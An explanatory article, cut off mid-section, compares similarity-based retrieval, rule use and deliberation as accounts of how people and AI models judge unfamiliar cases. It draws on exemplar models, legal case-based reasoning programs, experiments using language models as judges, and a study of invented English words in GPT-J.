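# How AI models judge situations they have never met: analogy, rules or deliberation

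## Three ways to decide a case never seen before

A novel case is a situation that does not closely match any that a person or machine has learned from. Artificial intelligence (AI) models face such cases constantly. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a very large set of examples. People then give it problems that the examples do not cover, such as an invented word that needs an ending or a chess position under changed rules. The model answers anyway, and the answer alone does not show how the model reached it. Psychologists studied the same problem in people long before language models existed, and most of the concepts come from their work.

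A cook finds a jar of fermented bean paste that has been open in the fridge for three weeks. She has never had one before. She may compare it to miso, another salty bean paste, which kept for months, and decide to keep this jar too. She may instead follow a rule to throw out anything that has been open for more than 14 days. Or she may weigh the consequences of each choice. The paste is probably harmless, because so much salt leaves bacteria little water to grow in, but a mistake would put her in bed for two days and a new jar costs three pounds, so she throws it away. The rule and the calculation lead to the same decision here, and telling them apart would require another case, such as a jar that costs forty pounds.

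Similarity-based retrieval means deciding a case by the most similar stored cases. Rule use means applying a general condition, and simulated deliberation means working out the consequences of each option before choosing. These three are the candidates that psychologists have stated precisely enough to test, but there are others. For example, a language model may answer as a certain character, or persona, would.

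### Retrieval from stored cases

In a retrieval account, every remembered instance is an exemplar that can influence later decisions by itself. Programmers have built case-based reasoning systems on this principle. The most exact statement of it is the Generalized Context Model, a psychological theory. According to *The generalized context model* (2012), people represent a category such as birds by storing individual examples and classify a new object by its similarity to them. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the context model in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky extended it in the 1980s to features that vary continuously.

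The model places each case as a point in a space whose dimensions are its features. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance in that space:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

The number c is a sensitivity setting. When it is high, only very close cases count; when it is near zero, all stored cases count almost equally. The probability of an answer is then its share of the summed similarity:

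probability of answer A = (summed similarity to stored cases with outcome A) ÷ (summed similarity to all stored cases)

Suppose the cook remembers three jars and rates each from 0 to 5 for saltiness and wetness. The new paste scores 5 for saltiness and 3 for wetness. Distance here is the sum of the differences on the two scales, and c is 1.

| Stored jar | Saltiness | Wetness | Distance from new paste | Similarity | What happened |
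|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miso | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.368 | Kept |
| Pesto | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.135 | Spoiled |
| Hummus | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.050 | Spoiled |

The similarities add up to 0.553, and miso supplies 0.368 of that, so the model predicts "it will keep" with a probability of 67%. Raising c to 2 increases the probability to 87%, because the nearest jar then makes up a larger share of the total. Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* also weights each exemplar's similarity by how often the learner met it. If the cook has thrown away five spoiled jars of pesto instead of one, the probability that the same paste will keep drops from 67% to 34%.

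Adding ten units to every distance, so that the new jar resembles nothing in memory, shrinks each similarity by a factor of about 22,000. The factor cancels out in the division, so the answer is still 67%. A pure retrieval system can therefore produce equally confident answers for bizarre and familiar cases. The total similarity before division shows how unfamiliar a case is, but the classification formula discards this information. Nosofsky used the total to predict whether people would recognise an item as one they had seen before.

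Comparison with stored cases can also produce judgments that seem to require abstract knowledge. In a 1977 experiment, Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth taught people to sort descriptions of club members. The most typical members, whom participants had not seen during learning, received the most extreme classification ratings, while frequently seen members received the highest recognition ratings. Other researchers concluded that people must have stored something abstract alongside the instances. Nosofsky reproduced both patterns from instances alone, using a single adjustable number. The predicted and observed rankings correlated at 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition. Typical members could be classified without a stored abstraction because they were similar to many stored members of their own club and very different from those of the other.

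### Surface likeness and shared structure

All of this depends on which features the distance measures. Peanut butter looks more like bean paste than salt cod does, but salt cod is a better guide to whether the paste will keep, because it keeps for the same reason. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) summarises the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory of 1983, which distinguishes attributes, which belong to single objects (size, colour), from relations, which hold between objects (one orbits another). Two situations that share attributes but few relations match only in appearance, while two that share relations but few attributes are analogous. An electron does not look like a planet, but its relation to the nucleus is roughly like a planet's relation to the sun. Gentner added a principle of systematicity, which holds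 that people prefer mappings that preserve whole systems of connected relations to mappings that preserve isolated ones.

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak measured how well people use such structural analogies. They gave students a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way, and a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only two of Duncker's own 42 subjects had found it, both with prompting. Before the puzzle, some of Gick and Holyoak's students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so the general splits the army and sends the groups down many roads at once.

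To use the story, a solver has to represent both situations, map one onto the other (fortress to tumour, army to rays, general to doctor) and use the mapping to construct the missing solution. The mapping is imperfect because the mines destroy the army, whereas the rays themselves cause the destruction. The solver has to think abstractly enough to ignore that mismatch but concretely enough to produce a treatment.

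Students managed this easily when given a hint to use the story. In the first experiment, all ten students who had read it proposed converging rays, compared with none of the ten who had read no story. The second experiment used written booklets so that experimenters couldn't steer the students. It also included a story in which the general uses the same solution for a different problem, staging an impressive parade. Of the students who read the fortress story, 76% reached a full or partial version of the solution, compared with 49% of those who read the parade story and 8% of those who read no story.

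Fewer students solved the puzzle without a hint. In the fourth experiment, students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones. Of the 12 who were then told that one of the stories might help, 11 (92%) solved the puzzle. Of the 15 who were given no hint, 3 (20%) solved it, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well. When students had memorised only the fortress story, 43% found the solution before any hint and 76% in all. Pedone et al. (2001) put the typical solution rates across such studies at about 10% with no story, 30% with a dissimilar story and no hint, and a further 50% after the hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) noted that unprompted transfer is much rarer when the two problems come from different domains and look different.

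So people can have the right precedent in memory and be able to apply it, yet still not think of it. They tend to recall cases that look similar on the surface, but what they can then do with a case depends on its structure. Analogies can also lead people towards a wrong answer or away from other ideas. When the general in the story dug a tunnel, 8 of 10 readers suggested an operation, which the puzzle expressly rules out, compared with 5 of 10 students who had read no story. In the second experiment, 28% of the students without a story thought of protecting or desensitising the healthy tissue, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress.

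### Rules

A rule consists of a condition and an action, and it applies to any case that meets the condition, regardless of which remembered cases resemble it. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) distinguishes rules from similarity by how each matches a new item to stored knowledge. A rule needs a strict match, so a condition such as "the jar has been open for more than 14 days" is either met or not. The condition is also more abstract than the item, since it mentions only one of the item's properties. Similarity uses partial matches, which vary in degree, between equally specific descriptions.

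Two other combinations are possible. Strict matching to specific instances gives a memory bank, which can repeat old answers but has none for new items. Partial matching to an abstraction gives some versions of prototype theory, in which a new animal counts as a bird if it shares enough of the typical features of birds. Whether a piece of knowledge is a rule or a stored case depends on how a mind or machine uses it, not on its form. "Monkeys like bananas" serves as a rule when someone applies it to a particular monkey, and as a stored case when someone concludes from it that gorillas probably like bananas too.

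How often a pure rule has been used does not affect how it applies, because the rule contains no record of past instances. The 14-day condition applies to the first jar of bean paste exactly as it does to the thousandth jar of pesto. A common test for rule use is therefore whether learners perform as well on new items as on old ones. This prediction covers only the application of a rule already learned. Frequency can still influence which rule a learner picks up, and a learner may recognise the condition more reliably in familiar surroundings.

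### Deliberation and the simulation of one option

In textbook deliberation, the decision maker lists the options, sets and weights criteria, scores each option and picks the best. The psychologist Gary Klein looked for this procedure among fire commanders and seldom found it. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult, non-routine incidents, and asked about 156 points where the officer could have acted differently. At more than 80% of these points, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type, which brought a typical response to mind. Fewer than 12% showed any sign of the officer comparing two or more options side by side.

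These interviews led to the recognition-primed decision model. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, described three levels of the model. At the simplest level, the commander recognizes a familiar pattern and from it knows what to expect, which cues to watch, which goals are plausible and what to do. At the second level, events violate those expectations, and the commander builds a new account of what is going on. At the third, the commander doubts the action and imagines carrying it out. If it would work, the commander goes ahead; if it would nearly work, the commander modifies it; if it can't be fixed, the commander drops it and considers the next. The commander takes the first workable option, whether or not a better one exists.

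One incident shows the whole process. A semi-conscious woman hung face down on the metal supports of a sign at a highway overpass. The officer in charge first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined the crew turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger everyone. He imagined fastening it from behind and saw that it would strain her back. He considered a rescue strap and rejected it for the same reasons. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters wear on ladders, which close at the back with a single buckle, and he ordered one. He decided all this in less than a minute. The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the officer realised that a plain rope tied to her wrists would have been simpler. He had not thought of it because crews no longer saw ropes as rescue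 tools.

Simulation can only test the options that recognition supplies, and it is only as good as the knowledge of cause and effect behind it. Researchers call this knowledge a world model, an internal representation of a domain's state and how it changes. The officer's world model was good enough for him to reject two devices (tests the next day confirmed his worry about her back), but it did not include the slack in the belt. The evidence is also limited, because Klein and colleagues relied on memories of past incidents and had to infer many of the decision points, since the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing anything. In such an interview, an officer who quickly compared options and forgot doing so would look the same as one who never compared them.

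### Kinds of novelty

A case can be new in different ways. The mildest is a gap inside the known range, as when the cook has kept pastes that were slightly saltier and slightly less salty than this one. A new combination of known parts is harder to judge. For example, she may know fermented beans and food in oil but never have had fermented beans in oil. A rule or goal can also change, even when the jar itself is familiar. If the fridge has broken down, all the jars she remembers are from when it worked. If she is cooking for a hospital patient, the same risk of illness matters far more.

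For an AI model, we also need to specify whether the known cases came from training or from the prompt. After the main training, developers often apply fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. With in-context learning, the model picks up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A case may therefore be absent from the training data but closely match an example in the prompt. Researchers call a case out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different range or kind of data than the training data. The term doesn't specify how far the case is from the training data or in what way it differs.

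New combinations are especially useful for telling mechanisms apart. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) uses them in a test. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple diamond labelled "fep", and then has to name a green circle. Rule users and exemplar users both answer "dax", because the circle shares only its colour with anything seen before. In a second condition, the learning examples also include a purple circle labelled "fep". A rule user now has even better grounds to go by colour, because diamonds have carried both labels. An exemplar user has conflicting evidence, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. The drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second therefore measures reliance on exemplars. Simple linear models showed no drop, while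 Gaussian processes, a statistical method that generalises by closeness to the training points, showed a large one. Neural networks fell in between, and the larger ones behaved more like exemplar users, though all were small networks on a toy problem. The design matters more than the scores, because anyone can apply it to a system without looking inside.

### What each account predicts

The same logic applies when an experimenter deletes the stored cases similar to a test item, makes some cases more common, changes details that should not matter, or announces a new rule.

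| Change | Retrieval | Rule | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neighbouring cases | Answer moves towards the nearest cases left | No change | Little change, but fewer options may come to mind |
| Make one outcome more frequent | Answer moves towards that outcome | No change | May change which option comes up first, not whether it works |
| Alter an irrelevant detail | Answer shifts if the detail counts in the distance | No change if the condition omits the detail | No change if no consequence depends on it |
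| Alter a rule or goal | Old answers persist until new cases accumulate | Answers change at once wherever the new rule applies | Answers change wherever the consequences or their value do |

The entries for deliberation are deductions from Klein's model, since his interviews varied none of these things. The other two accounts have a longer experimental record. If enough neighbours are removed, a test item lies beyond everything the learner has seen. Hahn and Chater discuss experiments that test this, such as one in which people learn to press a button for longer when a stimulus is larger. A learner who copied the nearest case would respond to an extra-large stimulus with the longest press so far. People can press for even longer, which is strong evidence against copying. It is weaker evidence for a rule, because a network with one input and one output would extrapolate in the same way without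 representing any rule.

Irrelevant details seriously impair simple retrieval. Hahn and Chater cite a result showing that, for a given accuracy, the nearest-neighbour method needs exponentially more stored cases as the number of irrelevant features grows. The usual remedy is to let the learner weight some dimensions more heavily than others. Nosofsky and Johansen treat similarity as dependent on context in this way, varying with attention to particular dimensions and with the sensitivity setting. This weighting makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. A retrieval system that has learned to ignore everything except the number of days since opening will behave very much like one that applies the 14-day rule.

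A rule-based system can take in a general statement, such as "the fridge is broken", and apply it everywhere. A system that stores cases learns by adding instances, so it cannot store a general statement directly. However, rule-based systems are poor at learning from experience, because many different revisions of the rules will fit the same new observation.

### Whether behaviour can tell them apart

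Hahn and Chater asked whether any behaviour could distinguish similarity from rules in general. Each seems able to mimic the other. Computing a similarity is a procedure, which could be written down as a rule. Any rule can also be made to look like a similarity judgement if two items count as identical when the rule gives the same output for both, and as wholly different when it does not. A less artificial example is the rule "If a creature has at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots, call it a builder". It sorts creatures exactly as comparison with a prototype would, and so does a very simple neural network.

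Hahn and Chater answered that the processes differ even when the outputs agree. The artificial similarity measure fails because real similarity comes in degrees and is greatest for identical items. More important, a system follows a rule only if a representation of that rule has a causal effect on what the system does. Newton's laws describe the planets' orbits, but no representation of those laws causes the planets to move as they do, whereas a motorist stops at a red light because she knows the traffic code. By this standard, Hahn and Chater concluded that the standard neural networks of their day used neither similarity nor rules, because activity flows through a network's weights without any stored past inputs or rules to match against. This conclusion does not directly apply to current language models, which keep the whole prompt available while they work. They can compare a new item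 with examples in the prompt, and they can write out a rule and then apply it.

Some researchers doubt that rules and similarity are so fundamentally different. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, argued that both are special cases of Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs every hypothesis by how well it accounts for the examples. The learner seems to follow a rule when one hypothesis is clearly the most probable, but averaging over many plausible hypotheses produces graded judgements that look like similarity. Emmanuel Pothos, in *The rules versus similarity distinction* (2005), also sought a single account, in which the two differ in how many of an item's features enter into the decision. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected that this defines rules and similarity by what was previously seen as a consequence of using them. The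 objection also applies to the test by Dasgupta and colleagues, who define their measure in much the same way as Pothos, because the test shows which features a system relies on but not whether it represents a rule.

Hahn and Chater thought that in practice no single experiment could decide between the two classes of theory, because almost everything a theory predicts depends on which rules or similarities it assumes. Several kinds of evidence pointing the same way could be persuasive, though. Errors are a promising kind, because someone who misremembers a rule should go wrong on all the cases it covers, while someone who misremembers a single case should go wrong only on similar ones. Verbal reports can also help if independent measures confirm them, since people sometimes report rules that they did not follow. Researchers studying AI models have further options that psychologists lack,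 since they can sometimes search the training data for near matches, retrain a model without them, or trace the computation inside the network.

Hahn and Chater also doubted that rules or similarity alone could handle real-world cases. Common-sense rules nearly always have exceptions, and judging by similarity requires background knowledge about which features matter. They expected the two to work together within a single task, as when a cook follows the 14-day rule for everything except miso.

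## Legal disputes: arguing from precedents

Behaviour alone rarely shows how a system reached its answer, so it helps to start with programs whose mechanism is known because programmers built it in. Case-based reasoning is an engineering method for solving new problems by retrieving stored cases. It grew out of work by Roger Schank and his students at Yale in the early 1980s, and Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described it in 1994 as a cycle of four steps. The program *retrieves* stored cases that resemble the new problem. It *reuses* their solution, adapting it where the problems differ. Someone tests the result, in the world or in a simulation, and *revises* whatever fails. The program then *retains* the new case and its corrected solution as a precedent for later problems. A program that learns rules generalises from its examples before it receives a new problem, whereas a case-based program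 generalises only after receiving the problem, and only as far as that problem requires.

The method fits law well, because courts in common-law countries such as the United States must follow earlier decisions on similar facts. Kevin Ashley wrote the first program of this kind, HYPO, for his 1987 dissertation, supervised by Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. HYPO covers US trade secret law, in which a company (the plaintiff) accuses someone (the defendant) of taking its confidential information.

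### How HYPO describes and ranks cases

HYPO held thirty cases, indexed by thirteen dimensions. A dimension is a respect in which a case can be stronger or weaker for one side. Its definition specifies which facts must be present for it to apply, which one or two of them determine a case's position on it, and which direction favours which side. On the voluntary disclosure dimension, for example, the plaintiff's case is weaker if the plaintiff has revealed the secret to more people.

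The user enters the facts of a new dispute in HYPO's format. HYPO lists the dimensions that apply or nearly apply, and retrieves the cases that share them. One precedent is more "on point" than another if it shares with the new dispute everything the other does, and something more. If each precedent shares something the other doesn't, HYPO leaves them unranked. Unlike psychologists' exemplar models, it never adds up a similarity score.

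Vincent Aleven's CATO (1997), a program based on HYPO that teaches law students to argue from cases, replaced HYPO's dimensions with 26 simpler factors. Each factor is either present or absent and favours one side. This format leaves out much of the real case. For example, the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) represents the Yokana precedent with three factors: a former employee brought development materials along, the plaintiff had disclosed information to outsiders, and the product could be reverse-engineered.

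### One dispute, step by step

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that sues a former employee for taking trade secrets. The employee knew the information was confidential, but the company had no security measures and had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement. In the paper's precedent, Company B also had no security measures, and it lost. The table adds an invented precedent, Company C, to show how the ranking works.

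| Factor | Favours | New dispute | Company B (lost) | Company C (won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security measures | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff waived confidentiality | Defendant | Yes | No | No |
| Defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff | No | No | Yes |

HYPO builds an argument in three turns. The employee's side first cites Company B, which also failed to protect its information and lost. The company's side can reply in two ways, which *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes for CATO. It can distinguish the precedent by pointing out that this employee knew the information was confidential, or it can cite a counterexample, a case with the opposite outcome that is at least as on point. Company C is one because its case shares both the lack of security and the defendant's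 knowledge with the new dispute, whereas Company B's shares only the lack of security. In the last turn, the employee's side distinguishes Company C by pointing out that it had not waived confidentiality and that its opponent had bribed someone.

A difference counts as a distinction only if it weakens the analogy for the side that cited the precedent. The waiver also separates the new dispute from Company B, but the company gains nothing by mentioning it, because the waiver makes the employee's position even stronger than that of the defendant who won. An ordinary distance measure would treat the waiver as one more mismatch, regardless of which side it helps.

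### When no precedent settles the dispute

HYPO produces arguments for both sides but no verdict. This failure to decide is useful because the user can see when the best precedents conflict or when none exists. The exemplar formula in the previous section, by contrast, gives a confident answer even when nothing in memory resembles the new case.

The program can also invent cases by making a dispute stronger or weaker along a dimension, pushing it to an extreme, or adding the missing fact that would turn a near miss into a match. For the dispute above, it might suppose that the company had also revealed its secret to thousands of outsiders. Hypotheticals help a lawyer find out what a decision would depend on, and they can stand in for a standard case that no court has heard. But they carry no authority, because no court has decided them. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*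 (2022) likewise says that past decisions show which of two opposing sets of factors is stronger, and that where there are none, the judge has to express a preference.

HYPO has more trouble with a new kind of fact than with a new combination of familiar ones. Suppose a rival reconstructs a company's trade secret by questioning its customer-service chatbot. The person who enters the facts has to decide whether this is deception, reverse engineering or neither, and so does much of the analogical reasoning before HYPO starts. HYPO also cannot find a purely structural analogy, like the one between the fortress and the tumour, because it connects cases only through the dimensions they share.

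### Analogy or rule application

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, reviewed the main programs and found that the field had moved from analogy towards rule application. CABARET, which Rissland and David Skalak built for income tax law, already combined precedents with written rules. Two models by the philosopher John Horty, restated in *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), show that the step from analogy to rule application can be small.

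In Horty's result model, a precedent binds a court only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. In the reason model, the earlier court names some of the winner's factors as sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side, and later courts must respect that ranking. Suppose the company in the example had never waived confidentiality, and the court in Company C's case had relied only on the defendant's knowledge. Under the reason model, the company must win because that court ranked knowledge above a lack of security. Under the result model, the question stays open because the new case lacks the bribery that strengthened Company C's case. If the company did waive confidentiality, the precedent doesn't settle the case under either model.

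The reason model thus works like a rule that holds until the other side raises a factor the earlier court did not weigh. Factors are rule-like in Hahn and Chater's sense, since they match strictly and are more abstract than the cases. But their ranking comes from individual decisions, so removing one decision can change what the law requires. *Aarm Wrestling*, which compares Horty's model with an analogical one, concludes that the better choice depends on the theorist's goals and assumptions about law. These programs therefore combine rules and analogy, and researchers can identify exactly which parts rely on each.

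### Language models as judges

Nobody can do that for a language model, because it receives a dispute as ordinary text, without predefined factors. Researchers have instead varied the text and checked whether the model's verdict changed.

The design comes from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), in which US federal judges decided a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and, separately, which side a weak precedent favored. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent but never mentioned the defendant's character. *Can Law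 Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) found the opposite pattern in 91 law students, who followed the law regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Posner and Saran tried to make it more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

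Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used an experiment on rules and standards that Klerman and Spamann (2022) had run with 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. A court in Wyoming or South Dakota has to decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska governs a car accident. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which would normally be the other state, because both parties live there. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time under both the rule and the standard, but some other models did not.

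| Who decided | Case | Effect of precedent or law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | War crimes | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | War crimes | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | War crimes | Strong | None detected |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | Weak at best | None detected |
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | Car accident | Complete | None |

Human judges repeatedly show a weak response to the law. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) also found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries. The usual summary, that humans feel sympathy and machines follow the law, fits only the war crimes case.

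A rule whose condition leaves out the defendant's character would explain the models' steadiness, but imitation of judicial opinions would explain it equally well. In a 2026 lecture summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that AI learns the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which leave out many of the real motives. A model that imitates the judges in those opinions would ignore sympathy because judges do so on paper. If so, models given a different role should behave differently, and there is some evidence that they do. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models playing jurors with assigned profiles stuck to early impressions and favoured defendants with whom they had an affinity. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited,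 suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The juror results count against that suggestion, although the comparison is loose because the cases and models differed from Posner and Saran's.

These disputes were also less novel than they look. The war crimes case came from a real tribunal, and both experiments were published before the models used to repeat them came out, so the training data may have included discussions of them.

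### Finding differences and weighing them

Judging which of many differences matter is harder than choosing between two states. Zhang and colleagues tested this harder task on 253 pairs of generated cases with four factors each. In CATO, factors support broader concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential. The prompt included a diagram of these links. One side can emphasise a distinction if the other case has no factor that supports the same concern. The opponent can downplay it if the other case has a different factor that does. Both may be possible at once, because one factor can bear on several concerns. A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. The employee's knowledge is significant in the comparison with Company B, where nothing else suggested that the defendant had notice.

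Every model listed the distinctions perfectly. The scores fell when the models had to weigh them.

| Model | Weighs one distinction correctly | Finds exactly the significant ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, without written reasoning | 30% | 0% |

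The scoring in the last column is strict, since one wrong item makes the whole list count as wrong. A model that weighs each of four distinctions correctly 79% of the time, independently, would get all four right 38% of the time, which is close to Qwen3's score. The same calculation predicts 72% for GPT-5, which actually scored 23%, so accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. The prompt also stated the rules for significance, so the models failed at carrying out a long procedure, which is little evidence of how well they sense what matters in law. For example, gpt-oss-120b once overlooked a single link in the diagram and declared a distinction significant even though the other case contained a substitute.

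Written reasoning clearly helped, as the two Qwen3 rows show. Zhang and colleagues also report that models wrote more when they were wrong. GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) on wrong answers about single distinctions and 3,081 on correct ones, though Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly less when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that unfocused overthinking explains the pattern, but harder problems could cause both the extra length and the errors.

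Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for the factors inside three small models. Simple classifiers could detect each of the 26 factors in a passage from a model's internal activity, with almost no errors. However, a classifier that saw only words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the models may have registered typical wording rather than the legal idea. In the smallest model, the same internal feature was the best single indicator both that a product *could* be reverse-engineered and that someone *had* done so, which the law treats as separate facts. Zhang and Ashley did not test whether the models use this information when they compare cases.

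### Whether formalism is a fault

Posner and Saran think GPT-4o's formalism makes it a worse judge. It decided the way students do, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *Cyber-U*, quote Posner and Saran's view that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome.

The experiments support this less well than it seems. They show that judges differ from students, but not that the differences improved any decision. No judge wrote down sympathy for a war criminal as a reason, which is odd if it was a considered one. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error but accepts that a standard gives judges discretion, so some of the errors may have been good judgement. But judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to follow the older, rigid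 rule, as Spamann and Klerman noted in a 2023 post about the car accident experiment, and this looks more like habit than good judgement.

When existing law covers a new dispute and only the people and places have changed, consistency is a merit because the parties can predict the result and similar people get similar treatment. But precedent doesn't settle every dispute. In the case of the company that waived confidentiality, someone has to decide whether the employee's knowledge outweighs the company's carelessness. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments included such a question. Posner wants a human to decide close calls, so that people can argue about the decision.

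Judges can also do more than obey or break a rule. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, told Rapoport that she would follow binding law even if it forced her to create a bad precedent. She would probably announce the decision from the bench instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote saying she disliked the result, and she might urge the higher court to reconsider. She would be classed as a formalist in an experiment that records only who won.

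## Invented words: choosing between -ity and -ness

Researchers can ensure that invented words are new to a model, unlike the published cases in the experiments on AI judges, by searching its training data and discarding any words that appear there. Psychologists have used invented words since 1958, when Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a creature called a wug, then a drawing of two, and asked them to complete "Now there are two ___". A child who answers "wugs" has not heard the word before, but could have formed it either by a rule that adds -s or by analogy with "bugs", "mugs" and "rugs".

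In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied English nouns formed from adjectives by adding -ity or -ness, such as "sensitivity" and "selfishness". They chose these nouns because rules and stored examples lead to different answers about them. They tested GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 with six billion weights. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each word occurred in it.

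### Regular and variable endings

The adjective's own ending affects which suffix it takes, and some endings are much more consistent than others.

| Adjective ending | Example | Different nouns in -ity | Different nouns in -ness |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | available | 11,081 | 1,034 |
| -ish | selfish | 0 | 1,502 |
| -ive | sensitive | 4,508 | 2,438 |
| -ous | luminous | 1,372 | 2,450 |

Invented adjectives with regular endings can't show whether a model is using a rule or an analogy. For "friquish", a rule that adds -ness after -ish gives "friquishness", and so does comparison with stored words, because every similar word in -ish took -ness. For "cormasive", the rule and the analogy can give different nouns, because real adjectives in -ive take both suffixes and the analogy depends on which of those adjectives are most similar to "cormasive".

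A program generated 50 invented adjectives for each of the four endings. Hofmann and colleagues checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred in the Pile. They then compared the probabilities that GPT-J assigned to the -ity and -ness forms of each adjective, averaging the results over 12 prompts.

### A rule learner and an exemplar learner

To interpret GPT-J's choices, the researchers fitted two psychological models to the real adjectives and nouns in the Pile. The first, the Minimal Generalization Learner, compares pairs of words, finds what they share, and merges the results into broader and broader rules. Each rule's reliability score is the share of matching words it gets right, adjusted for how few words match. A new word gets the suffix of the most reliable rule it matches. The second model is the Generalized Context Model, the exemplar model from the first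 section, with similarity measured by sound.

Each model can learn from word types or word tokens. A type is a distinct word, and a token is a single occurrence of it. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, so it counts once for a model that learns from types and 1,544 times for one that learns from tokens.

The rule learner and the exemplar model can differ on the invented adjective "pepulative". For the rule learner, -ity is the most reliable choice after -tive, so it predicts "pepulativity" whether it counts types or tokens. Of the nouns formed from real adjectives in -lative, 88 end in -ity and 27 in -ness, so the exemplar model also predicts "pepulativity" when it counts types. But some of the closest neighbours have very common nouns in -ness. For example, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26. When the exemplar model counts tokens, these neighbours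 outweigh the -ity majority and it predicts "pepulativeness", as did GPT-J.

One word proves little, so the researchers calculated how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
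| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The exemplar model that counts tokens matches GPT-J best on both variable endings, but its lead is modest. On -ive it beats the token-based rule learner by 2.6 percentage points, or about one word in 50, which is not statistically significant. On -ous it beats the better rule learner by about two words in 50, which is significant. When both models count types, the rule learner matches GPT-J better on both endings. Even the best model mispredicts about three in ten of GPT-J's choices. Hofmann and colleagues say the results eliminate the possibility that rules produce all of these nouns. The results count against this particular rule learner on -ous, but another set of rules might do better.

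### How often the model had seen a word

The stronger evidence comes from real words. According to the rule theories that Hofmann and colleagues tested, speakers who know a rule don't memorize the words it produces, so they store "rotate" but not "rotated". If GPT-J worked this way, how often "selfishness" appeared in its training data wouldn't affect how strongly it favors that word over "selfishity".

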